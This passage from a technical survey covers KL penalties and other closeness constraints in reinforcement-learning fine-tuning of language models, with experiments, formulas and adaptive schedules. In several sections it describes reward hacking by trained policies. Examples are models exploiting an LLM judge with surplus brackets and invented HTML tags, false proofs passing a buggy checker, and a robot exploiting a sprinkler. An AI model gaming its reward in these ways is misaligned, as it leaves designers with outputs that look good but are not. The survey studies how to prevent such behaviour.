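In the same five environments, max-min training gave better worst-case rewards than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case rewards are unsurprising, since max-min training optimises for them. The evaluation also excluded trajectories outside the anchor's range, where the worst-case reward has no lower limit. In a broader and more informative test, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulators. The max-min policy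 had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

The set of all correlated rewards includes many implausible ones, and guarding against them may make a policy too cautious. A second version therefore assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commute time, with unknown weights. The weights of the worst-case reward then show which flaws a policy is most exposed to. This version did best when the assumed features were right and lost part of its advantage when the true reward depended on other features.

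Both versions still need a value for $r$. Liu and colleagues trained policies with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case reward, which they could do without using the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. But assuming a higher correlation also rules out some of the worst rewards, so a policy's worst-case score can be good partly because the assumption was optimistic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best $r$.

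## When the constraint blocks legitimate gains

A closeness penalty penalises useful and harmful departures from the anchor equally if they are the same size. A *blocked gain* is a change that would raise the true reward but is prevented or shrunk by the penalty. The penalised objective ranks a new policy above the anchor only if the proxy reward rises by more than $\beta$ for each nat of divergence. Suppose a correct answer earns one point of proxy reward and the anchor gives that answer one time in a million. A policy that always gives the correct answer is 13.8 nats from the anchor, so it ranks below the anchor whenever $\beta$ exceeds 0.072, whatever the answer's true value.

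The constraint can block legitimate gains when the anchor is weak, because every good policy is then far from it. Even with a strong anchor, the constraint can block a good behaviour that the anchor rarely shows, such as an unusual method of proof. If the proxy is already accurate, the penalty has few errors to protect against and may do little except slow training.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that keeping a policy close to its anchor suppresses potentially valuable improvement. Their experiments show that other kinds of caution can do this too. A policy trained to maximise its reward under the worst plausible reward model peaked at a true reward of 0.79, as scored by a held-out model, while plain PPO reached 1.20. A policy trained to minimise its worst-case *regret*, the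 shortfall from the best policy under the same plausible reward, reached 1.43. Wang and colleagues explain that the worst-case reward method can ignore how the proxy ranks responses, while the regret method uses that ranking to determine where to be cautious.

### The same penalty with a reliable and an unreliable reward

Ackermann and colleagues tested how the benefit of a KL penalty depends on the reward's reliability. They trained two small language models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a rule compared the final answer with the known solution. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model scored correctness from 1 to 5, given the problem, the known solution and the response. Both versions gave up to 2 points for correctness and added the same formatting bonuses, which totaled up to 3 points. Both also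 used the same anchors and test problems, and every run with a KL penalty used $\beta=0.05$.

| Test accuracy | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's gain by 7.9 percentage points, or 16% of its gain without a penalty. That is much larger than the spread across three random seeds, which was about one point. The larger model's gain fell by only half a point, which could be chance, since no spread is reported for it.

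With the model as judge, the larger policy's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5% with the penalty, but fell to 1.9% without it as the policy learned to exploit the judge. Ackermann and colleagues observed tricks such as surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. If we treat unpenalised training on the rule as training on the true reward, the penalised policy obtained 51% of the attainable gain, and the unpenalised one lost about as much as it could have gained. The smaller policy did slightly better with the penalty than without it, but the difference is within the variation between seeds.

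The same $\beta$ therefore reduced one policy's accuracy and prevented another's collapse on the same task. A designer can't choose $\beta$ from the anchor or the task alone, because the right value also depends on how reliable the proxy is. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem implies the same.

The accuracy loss under the rule-based reward is much larger than the exact solution predicts. At $\beta=0.05$, a two-point reward multiplies the odds of success by $e^{40}$, so the exact optimum would solve almost every problem. For a problem that the anchor solves 3% of the time, reaching 99% takes at least 3.4 nats of divergence. This adds a penalty of about 0.17 points but raises the expected reward by about 1.9 points. The calculation is approximate, because the training software applied the penalty token by token, but the gain is far larger than the penalty. The penalty probably reduced accuracy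 by slowing training down, since real updates use far more divergence than they need. If so, a longer run at the same $\beta$ might recover some of the lost accuracy, but the experiment did not test this.

The rule-based reward was also an imperfect proxy, since it rewarded formatting more than correctness. Without a penalty, the smaller model sacrificed accuracy for formatting bonuses. The gradient penalty, which has no term for distance from the anchor, led to slightly worse formatting but more correct answers. But part of its advantage over the KL penalty may come from tuning. Ackermann and colleagues reused $\beta=0.05$ from other experiments without adjusting it, and the gradient-penalty runs used a higher learning rate.

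Results from two small models at one value of $\beta$ can't show where the best $\beta$ lies or how it changes with the size of the policy. The smaller model's starting score of 3% may partly reflect answers in the wrong format, so some of its gain may have come from learning to use the required tags. A more capable policy could find errors in a rule that these models never found, and a more capable judge would be harder to fool. When a 4-billion-parameter judge replaced the original one, the smaller policy did as well without a penalty as it had with the gradient penalty and the weaker judge, so improving the reward can remove some of the need for a penalty.

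Ackermann and colleagues used a learned reward model to train policies to follow general instructions. They tuned $\beta$ for each model size and stopped each run early based on its training win rate. The KL penalty raised the final win rate from 21.7% to 27.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for a 3-billion-parameter policy. Because the unpenalised runs also stopped early, these results are some evidence against the claim that a penalty does no more than early stopping, but they don't refute it because the policies were not compared at equal distances from the anchor.

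### When the anchor is too weak

If the anchor is weak, tuning $\beta$ may not help. A penalty loose enough to permit a much better policy can also permit the exploits it was meant to prevent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies this problem in the traffic, insulin, pandemic and tomato-watering simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The traffic and insulin anchors imitated only a few demonstrations. The pandemic anchor came from the earlier experiments, in which even the best closeness penalty had produced little improvement.

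In the tomato world, for example, the anchor was trained in a layout with only a few tomatoes, so it waters three and ignores the rest. To do much better, a policy must visit places where the anchor never goes. One of those places is a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered, so the robot gets proxy reward for staying there. The penalty discourages both going to the sprinkler and going to the remaining tomatoes, but the proxy reward is higher at the sprinkler. Weakening the penalty is therefore likely to lead to the exploit before it leads to good watering.

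Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue, based on a search rather than a proof, that no $\beta$ is likely to give near-optimal behaviour with anchors like these. In three of the simulators, they tried two divergences and two kinds of occupancy measure, with seven coefficients for each divergence. For the pandemic, they used the best setting from the earlier work. They selected the best policies by true reward, which a real designer couldn't do, but these policies still did worse than the method they proposed.

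That method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, changes the proxy and drops the closeness penalty. It trains a policy on the current proxy, runs both that policy and the anchor, and collects judgments about which of two runs is better. It then fits a correction to the proxy from these judgments and repeats the process. The anchor no longer constrains the policy and only supplies runs to compare with the new policy's.

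A comparison of two runs doesn't by itself determine how to correct the proxy reward. If the anchor's run is better, the correction can raise the reward for what the anchor did or lower the reward for what the new policy did. The training loss favours the second option because one of its terms keeps the correction close to zero on the better run. Another term keeps the correction close to zero on both runs if the original proxy already ranked them correctly. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed both terms in the tomato world, the correction raised the reward for the anchor's route. New policies then copied that route and left the other tomatoes unwatered, so the anchor held back improvement even without a penalty for departing from it.

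Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato simulators, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. Performance was measured as the share of attainable gain. After two rounds, reward repair was well ahead of every alternative in three simulators. In traffic, it was level with a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons. Reward repair eventually beat the anchor in all four. In a repeat with nine random seeds, it significantly outperformed each competing comparison-based method in at least one round in every simulator except traffic.

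Replacing the anchor with a randomly initialised policy left performance largely unchanged, because comparison with even a poor policy's runs can expose a serious exploit. The quality of the proxy mattered more, and the method failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato world when it started from a random reward function. Reward repair therefore suits designers who have no good policy to imitate but can write down an imperfect but informative reward.

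An important limitation of the evidence is that a program made the comparisons, using the true reward with some random noise. People might find it hard to compare long runs of insulin treatment, and doubling the noise in the tomato world reduced performance. The repaired reward was also still a proxy, and in the insulin simulator, training on it for much longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse.

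The method can also stop improving too early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the anchor, but it may be far from the best policy. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including error-free comparisons and a sample of every run that either policy could produce. If the new policy wins every comparison with a weak anchor and the proxy also scores it higher each time, the comparisons no longer reveal the proxy's remaining errors.

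### Why many reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

Many developers who train language models on mathematics and code, including those of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, have removed the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues say the developers wanted to let the policy move farther from its base model. Matrenok and colleagues give the same reason for methods such as DAPO, a 2025 training recipe. The developers expect to lose less by removing the penalty when a program checks the final answer, because such a program is harder to exploit than a learned judge.

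In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert also says that rewards of this kind are much less prone to overoptimisation. He reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement. Removing it also saves computation, because the training program no longer has to keep the anchor and calculate its probabilities for every response.

For models that use tools over many turns, drift between the policy that generates responses and the policy being trained has become more urgent. Developers often generate responses with one program and calculate updates with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Some responses may also come from an older version of the policy. Training then uses the wrong probabilities, and the errors can build up over a long run. A penalty for distance from the original anchor doesn't measure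 this mismatch. Newer methods ignore tokens on which the two policies differ too much. Like PPO's clipping, this limits individual updates but not the total distance from the anchor.

Lambert and his co-authors measured the trade-off while training TMax, a model that works in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so their final recipe set $\beta$ to zero. The instabilities grew worse when a run had more than 10 assistant turns and did not occur when it had fewer than 5. Measuring the penalty's effect gives better evidence than pointing to a successful recipe without one, because such recipes usually change many other things at the same time.

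Setting $\beta$ to zero does not send the policy arbitrarily far from the anchor. Lambert shows a training run of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. *RL's Razor*, which he also describes, found that training on a model's own samples tends to reach solutions closer to the starting policy than other equally successful solutions. Samples from the current policy mostly show behaviour that is already likely under it, so each update starts from that behaviour.

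There are still reasons to keep the penalty. *RL's Razor* found that the divergence on a new task almost fully predicted how much performance the model lost on older tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. A rule that checks mathematics can be completely accurate and still not detect that the model is losing other skills. If the designers value those skills, the true reward covers more than the rule checks, and some of the gains that a penalty blocks are not worth having. Matrenok and colleagues also cite ProRL, which trained for an unusually long time, as evidence that a carefully designed KL penalty can improve both reasoning and stability.

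Accounts of what developers did sometimes conflict. Ackermann and colleagues say that Kimi K2's developers kept a KL penalty for stability, whereas Lambert says that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither the penalty nor an anchor. Developers have clearly moved away from the penalty in general, but Kimi K2 is weak evidence for either side.

### Does the training go beyond the base model?

A policy may not need to move far from its anchor if reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, but a penalty on that movement could block much larger gains if training can produce new kinds of solution. Researchers disagree about which happens, and they usually investigate by measuring *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. A gain at $k=1$ that disappears at large $k$ suggests *sharpening*, meaning that training concentrated probability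 on solutions the base model could already find.

The case for sharpening is that trained models often lose much of their advantage as the number of attempts grows. Matrenok and colleagues cite several studies with this result, and the experiments of Wu and colleagues are consistent with it. ProRL, however, reported that prolonged training expanded what a model could solve, and the model that solved 48 new questions in Wu and colleagues' experiments came from the ProRL project.

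More recent evidence suggests that sharpening is the usual result of ordinary training, but not an unavoidable one. Matrenok and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on mathematics. They tested both on the 2026 AIME, a difficult school competition held after the starting models were finished, so those models couldn't have seen the problems. Ordinary training helped most when the models had few attempts, and helped less as attempts were added. In a separate test on hard programming problems, the starting model caught up with the trained one given enough attempts.

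The KL penalty does not seem to have caused this pattern. Matrenok and colleagues compared GRPO without a KL term with A\*PO, an algorithm that fits the policy directly to the tilted anchor, and found very similar results in mathematics. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, but it suggests that removing the KL term isn't enough to prevent sharpening.

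In theory, the exact tilted policy would have a higher pass@$k$ than its anchor for any number of attempts $k$, because it raises the success rate on every problem that the anchor sometimes solves. A trained model that loses this advantage completely must have become worse on some problems. One likely reason is that all problems share the same network weights, so an update that helps one can harm another.

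Ackermann and colleagues observed losses of this kind in a run with a rule-based reward and no penalty. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems, and grouped the test questions by how often the starting model solved similar ones. Accuracy rose in every group during the first 250 steps. Between then and step 1,000, it fell by 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points in the four harder groups and rose by 0.9 in the easiest, but every group remained above its starting accuracy. They did no run with a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have prevented the later losses.

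#### Moving the pressure to harder problems

A fixed $\beta$ multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every problem, which leaves little room for improvement where successes are very rare. Matrenok and colleagues derive what happens when training instead maximises pass@k minus the usual KL penalty. The best policy is still a tilted anchor, but each problem has its own effective coefficient,

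$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\beta}{k(1-q)^{k-1}},$$

where $q$ is the new success rate on a single attempt. If $q$ is high, extra attempts already make success likely, so another increase in $q$ is worth little and the effective penalty is strong. If $q$ is low, the effective penalty is weaker than $\beta$.

The following table solves this equation for $\beta=0.2$.

| Anchor's success rate | New rate, ordinary training | New rate, pass@4 training | Effective β, pass@4 training |
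|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.3% | 67% | 1.40 |
| 1% | 60% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 26% | 0.12 |

For the hardest problem, training for four attempts raises the single-attempt success rate from 1.5% to 26%, without changing the anchor or $\beta$. But it also makes the gain on the easiest problem much smaller. The experiments showed a similar trade-off, as models trained for two or four attempts typically kept less of the single-attempt gain but overtook the ordinary models when given more attempts.

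Matrenok and colleagues can produce this effect with only one new attempt per problem at each training step, by adjusting either the penalty or the reward for that problem. They first estimate the anchor's success rates from a fixed set of samples. If the anchor fails in all of them, the samples can't distinguish a true rate of one in ten thousand from one in a billion. A first success is therefore still hard to find, even with a weaker penalty for hard problems.

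The dispute is partly about what counts as going beyond the base model. A base model may be able to succeed in principle but never do so in any practical number of attempts. Raising the probability of success from 0.01% to 26% is a legitimate gain, whether one calls it sharpening or a new ability. The evidence so far favours describing ordinary training on models with up to 14 billion parameters as sharpening, but it doesn't establish a limit for larger models, longer training or objectives that reward success over many attempts.

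### An improbable proof and an improbable exploit

The hardest case for a closeness constraint is when a new solution and a new exploit are equally unlikely under the anchor. Suppose a designer trains a model to write proofs, which a program checks. One possible response is a correct proof by a method the anchor almost never uses, and another exploits a bug in the checker. The anchor produces each response one time in a million. The checker gives each 1 point and every other response 0.

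The tilt multiplies the probabilities of a real proof and of a false proof that the checker accepts by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so they stay equal at every $\beta$. At $\beta=0.054$, the checker accepts about 99.5% of the policy's responses, but only half of those are real proofs. If a false proof is worth nothing, the policy has still improved a great deal. If a false proof does as much harm as a real proof does good, the average true reward is zero at every $\beta$, as it was under the anchor.

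A chi-squared penalty does not separate the two responses either, because they have the same anchor probability and proxy reward. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues does treat harmless and harmful exploits differently, because its guarantee depends on the correlation between proxy and true reward. That correlation is about 0.71 if the false proof is worthless and zero if it is as harmful as the other response is valuable, so the theorem offers no guarantee in the harmful case. But a designer would need millions of the anchor's responses to estimate the correlation.

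Staying close to the anchor helps if the anchor produces the exploit less often than the proof. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, the tilted policy would give a thousand real proofs for every false one. The same penalty would favour the exploit if the proof were rarer. In actual training, chance also matters, because the policy may find one response long before the other and reinforce it first.

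A gradient penalty might not separate exploits from good responses either. It works best when exploits sit on sharp peaks in the proxy reward and good responses do not. But changing one line of a correct proof can make it invalid, so the true reward may also have a sharp peak at the correct proof. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a smooth true reward is debatable for reasoning tasks.

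Better information about the reward can separate the responses without changing the anchor. Suppose a second check lowers the exploit's score by 0.25 points and leaves the proof's score unchanged. At $\beta=0.054$, the tilted policy then gives about 100 real proofs for every false one. The policy is equally sensitive to mistakes in the second check. If the check instead undervalued the unfamiliar proof by 0.25 points, the policy would give about 100 false proofs for every real one.

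## Changing the strength of the constraint during training

A fixed penalty coefficient $\beta$ may not suit a whole training run. Early on, a strong penalty can stop the policy from losing useful skills before those skills have led to any reward. Later, the same penalty can block improvements the policy could now make. Designers can change $\beta$ during training in three ways. A *controller* adjusts $\beta$ to hold the policy at a chosen distance from the anchor. An *annealed* penalty shrinks on a schedule set in advance. An *evidence-driven* rule changes the balance between penalty and proxy when some measurement suggests the proxy has become less reliable.

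If training solved the penalised problem exactly, the final policy would be the anchor tilted at the last value of $\beta$, and earlier values would not matter. A schedule can still help if it lets real training find or keep behaviour it would otherwise miss or lose, or if it ends at a better $\beta$ than the designers would have chosen.

### Holding the distance at a target

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced an early controller of this kind as an alternative to PPO's clipping. They wanted an adaptive penalty because a single $\beta$ rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of one problem. After each policy update, the program measures the KL divergence $d$ between the old policy and the new one and compares it with a target:

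- if $d$ is more than 1.5 times the target, it doubles $\beta$;
- if $d$ is less than the target divided by 1.5, it halves $\beta$;
- otherwise, it leaves $\beta$ alone.

With a target of 0.01 nats, $\beta$ stays the same when an update moves the policy by 0.0067 to 0.015 nats. Ten doublings multiply $\beta$ by about a thousand, so its initial value hardly matters. Like clipping, though, the rule limits the size of each update but not the total distance from a fixed anchor.

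Schulman and colleagues tested the controller on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With the best of three targets, the controller averaged 0.74, barely better than the 0.72 averaged with the best of four fixed coefficients. Clipping averaged 0.82.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the same idea to the distance from a fixed anchor, because runs with the same $\beta$ had ended at different distances. Their controller makes smaller changes, in proportion to the error. If $D_t$ is the current KL divergence from the anchor and $D^*$ is the target, the relative error $e_t$ and the next coefficient are

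$$e_t=\frac{D_t}{D^*}-1\ \text{ (cut off at}\pm0.2),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=(1+K e_t)\,\beta_t .$$

The *gain* $K$, which they set to 0.1, controls how fast $\beta$ adjusts. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9. The relative error is $9/6-1=0.5$, which the clip cuts to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by $0.1\times0.2=2\%$. If the policy stays that far above the target, $\beta$ doubles in about 35 updates, since $1.02^{35}\approx2$. In the style tasks, with one update per batch of 1,024 episodes, doubling would take about 36,000 of the run's 2 million episodes.

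Because of this cut-off, every distance above 7.2 nats raises $\beta$ by the same 2%, so $\beta$ grows no faster when the policy jumps to 60 nats than when it drifts to 8. But $\beta$ settles only when the distance equals the target, so over time the controller reaches the coefficient that matches a given divergence budget. It also corrects for the scale of the proxy. If all the reward model's scores doubled, the controller would eventually double $\beta$, leaving the ideal policy unchanged.

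Later projects changed the details of the controller. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally used a gain of 0.2, which doubles $\beta$ in about 18 updates when the error is at its maximum. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits, multiplies $\beta$ by an exponential function of the error and keeps it between fixed limits. The lower limit is useful because the divergence has a maximum value, and if the target is above that value, a controller without limits would keep lowering $\beta$ forever.

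A controller fixes the distance without using any information about whether that distance is right. In the three-response example, a target of 0.25 nats would hold the policy at $\beta=1$, where it is worse than the anchor. Choosing a target therefore requires the same knowledge of the true reward as choosing $\beta$. A controller is mainly useful for making runs with different seeds or reward models easier to compare, because they end at the same distance.

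Lambert reports that developers who still use a penalty have mostly returned to a small constant $\beta$. TRL, a software library for training language models, dropped its version of the controller in a rewrite. Another library, open-instruct, keeps $\beta$ constant at 0.05.

### Relaxing the penalty on a timetable

The clearest measurements of annealing come from games, where an anchor can help a new policy reach rewards it would rarely find alone. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world, such as navigating mazes and foraging for food. The teacher was a small network they had already trained on these tasks. A larger student network started from scratch and chose its own actions, but was penalized when its action probabilities differed from the teacher's. The student therefore started far from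 its anchor, the teacher, whereas in RLHF the policy usually starts as a copy of its anchor.

The scores in the next table are averages over the tasks, where 100 is human performance and each task's score is capped at 100. In the last column, the teacher is the anchor and the large network trained without a teacher is the directly trained policy.

| Weight of the penalty | Score at 1 billion frames | Score at 10 billion frames | Share of attainable gain |
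|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 | 100% |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 | 12% |
| 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 | 161% |
| 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.1 | 60.8 | 173% |
| 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.9 | 53.1 | 110% |
| 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 40.7 | 60.5 | 170% |
| 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.0 | 51.5 | 97% |
| 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.2 | 50.3 | 87% |

With a constant weight of 1, the student was nine points ahead of the network trained without a teacher after 1 billion frames, but almost eleven points behind it after 10 billion. The student ended barely above the teacher's score of 39.7. The penalty sped up early learning but later kept the student imitating the weaker teacher.

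The total amount of penalty seems to matter more than its starting weight. Multiplying the starting weight by the duration in billions of frames gives 1 or 2 for the three schedules that scored about 60, 4 for the two that scored 51.5 and 53.1, and 8 for the worst. Six schedules are too few to establish a rule, and each score is the average of the three best agents in a group that trained together. Schmitt and colleagues say it was not obvious in advance that the weight needed to be reduced quickly.

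They also let population-based training choose the schedule. It trains many agents in parallel, periodically replaces weak agents with copies of better ones, and randomly changes their settings. It scored 56.9, close to the best timetables, but it selects agents by their task scores, so it depends on the true reward. In another experiment, each task had its own teacher. The teacher for a game of laser tag with one opponent had learned almost nothing because it rarely met its opponent. Population-based training soon reduced that teacher's weight to zero, and the student still learned the game, using skills from a version with three opponents.

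#### Protecting skills that have not yet earned a reward

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) gradually reduced a KL penalty that kept the policy close to one that had learned to play Minecraft from online videos. The task was to make a diamond pickaxe within the first 10 minutes of a new game. This requires a long sequence of tools and materials, and each new item earned a reward. Reinforcement learning usually encourages exploration with a bonus for random actions, but random key presses almost never achieve anything in Minecraft. A skilled player needs about 970 consecutive actions just to make a crafting table. The KL penalty replaced this bonus, so when the policy had no reason to prefer one action to another, it acted like a human player instead of at random.

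The penalty also protected skills that had not yet earned any reward. The pretraining data showed players smelting iron, for example, but the pretrained policy never got far enough in its own games to do so. Training on the early rewards, such as those for wood, could erase this skill before the policy could use it. The project used the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, which averages over the anchor's actions. Unlike the usual $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, it therefore heavily penalizes a policy for abandoning something that the anchor often does.

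The penalty coefficient started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 after each iteration, falling to about 0.027 by the end of the run's roughly 4,000 iterations. The best policy reached a reward of about 25 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 games, and the policy learned to collect only the four items it could already make before training.

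The main experiment in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* compared a decaying penalty with no penalty, so it shows the value of the penalty more clearly than the value of reducing it. The two runs also differed in learning rate, because the run without a penalty needed a lower one. *VPT* reports reducing the penalty during training because a high coefficient prevented the policy from optimising the reward and a low one failed to protect its skills.

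Other projects adopted the method with different decay schedules. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), also in Minecraft, started the coefficient at 0.1 and multiplied it by 0.999 each iteration, which halves it about every 690 iterations. It found the penalty important even though training left most of the network's weights unchanged. *PIRLNav* (2023) used the method for robot navigation with a factor of 0.995, which halves the coefficient about every 140 updates. The amount of training in an iteration differs between projects, but there is no standard rate of decay.

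### What a timetable leaves unprotected

Both sets of experiments used rewards that the game itself computed, so relaxing the penalty carried little risk of exploiting a reward model's mistakes. The main objection to annealing concerns learned proxies. Early in training, the policy's responses resemble the ones that people judged to train the reward model. Later, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the reward model has to score new responses that may be unlike anything in its data. An annealing schedule therefore relaxes the penalty just as the policy reaches behaviour on which nobody has checked the proxy.

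In the three-response example, gradually lowering $\beta$ from 4 to 0.5 would move the policy past its peak on the true objective, and nothing in the schedule would stop it there. In the ideal case, dividing $\beta$ by the round number has the same effect as keeping $\beta$ fixed and resetting the anchor after each round.

The proxy can also be updated as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues gathered new human judgments on the current policy's responses and retrained the reward model 19 times during each run. They collected labels fastest at the start and had three quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point. On Reddit summaries, people preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a fixed reward model in 71% of comparisons. On the style tasks, collecting new labels during training made no difference. They did not combine this method with an annealed penalty, but the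 summarisation result suggests that new labels can extend the range in which a proxy is useful. If so, it would be safer to relax the penalty after new labels arrive than on a fixed schedule.

Keeping the penalty strong is not a complete defence, since Rafailov and colleagues note that the KL term alone has proved inadequate against reward hacking. Some researchers therefore try to make the reward model cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model against a policy that picks its highest-scoring responses. The reward model learns to score those responses low while still predicting people's recorded preferences, so a response should no longer get a high score merely because the data don't cover it. If this works, the policy can rely less on the penalty to prevent reward hacking, but the reward model could also undervalue good responses that are unfamiliar.

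### Stopping each proxy at its useful limit

Instead of following a timetable, designers can relax the constraint until the proxy reaches the value at which overoptimisation begins. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this value the *proxy point*. Their most successful method reverses the usual roles of reward and distance, by making closeness the objective and the proxy rewards the constraints:

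$$\max_\pi\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R_i]=\theta_i\ \text{ for each proxy } i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the proxy point of $\tilde R_i$. Each proxy has a weight $\mu_i$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, which the program adjusts during training. If a proxy's average is below its proxy point, its weight rises. If the average is above, the weight falls and can become negative, so that training pushes the proxy reward back down. The same technique can enforce a floor on task reward.

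The exact solution is again a tilted anchor, proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{\sum_i\mu_i\tilde R_i}$. With one proxy, this is the ordinary penalised optimum with $\beta=1/\mu$, so the method picks out a point on the frontier but cannot raise the frontier. In the three-response example, the proxy point is about 0.53, and the weight would settle where $\beta=2.15$. With several proxies, the method also finds their relative weights, which designers otherwise have to guess.

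The weights also produce a schedule opposite to annealing. While the proxies are below their limits, training puts little weight on closeness to the anchor. Once the proxies reach their limits, training puts more weight on closeness, which pulls the policy back towards the anchor as far as the constraints allow.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One proxy measured how closely the words matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. The true reward was an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety. To find the proxy points, they trained policies without a KL penalty and recorded where the true reward peaked. Because the two proxies were correlated, the best pair of limits differed from the two separate peaks and worked better.

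Across five random seeds, the constrained method beat PPO with fixed weights. Each method took ten runs to tune, to choose the best weights for PPO and to find the proxy points for the constrained method. When training lasted three times as long, the constrained policy was more stable. Limits 10% too low led to faster early progress but a lower final score, and limits 10% too high led to overoptimisation. A 10% error is large in this task because the charted intent scores around the peak ranged only from about 0.44 to 0.50.

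Finding the limits for this method requires measuring the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues searched for the limits within a single training run, repeatedly training to a proposed pair, measuring the true reward, and proposing another pair. This reached a strong score with much less total training, but they caution that the range of workable limits was small, so the search may have started near a good answer. They acknowledge that all their methods need at least some access to the true objective.

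*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the approach with a single language-model reward and used a gold reward model to find the proxy point. It also found that the function Moskovitz and colleagues used to bound the weights kept a weight high for too long after its proxy had reached the limit, so it used simple clipping instead.

Learned multipliers also have a theoretical weakness. The usual proofs show that the average of the policies from training approaches the solution, but they don't guarantee that the last policy does, and the last policy is the one developers use. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that averaging the parameters of a large model is infeasible. For limits on harmful output, it replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected harm exceeds its threshold. *Provable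 Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers and seeks a guarantee for the final policy. Neither approach helps to find a proxy point, because a proof of convergence to a limit doesn't show whether the limit is right.

### Penalties that follow uncertainty

Disagreement between reward models can show where a proxy is unreliable without any new human judgments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trains several reward models and uses them conservatively. One way to do this is to take the average score and subtract a coefficient times the variance across the models:

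$$\tilde R_{\text{cautious}}(x,y)=\text{mean}_i\,\tilde R_i(x,y)-\lambda\,\text{variance}_i\,\tilde R_i(x,y).$$

Suppose three models score a familiar response 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one 0.8, 2.0 and 3.5. The strange response has the higher average, 2.1 against 2.0. With $\lambda=0.5$, its cautious score falls to about 1.5, while the familiar response stays just under 2.0. The penalty depends on how much the models disagree, so an unusual response on which they agree loses nothing. A KL penalty would reduce the score of every response that the policy had made more likely than it was under the anchor, however reliable its reward.

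In experiments with a gold reward model, conservative use of the ensemble always reduced overoptimisation under PPO and beat training on a single reward model. Adding a small KL penalty prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance. The designer can compute the disagreement without the true reward, but needs the true reward to choose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ well, unless they can reuse values from a similar task. The method also can't detect an error that all the models share. If people's comparisons favoured long answers, every model might overrate them, and the variance would stay low.

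A signal of this type could also control $\beta$ directly. *InfoRM* (2024) computes an indicator from a reward model's internal representation of responses and reports that it detects overoptimisation on a wide range of datasets. A training program could strengthen the penalty or stop training when the indicator rises above a threshold, but setting the threshold would again require some examples in which the true reward is known to have fallen.

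#### Varying β between tokens and batches

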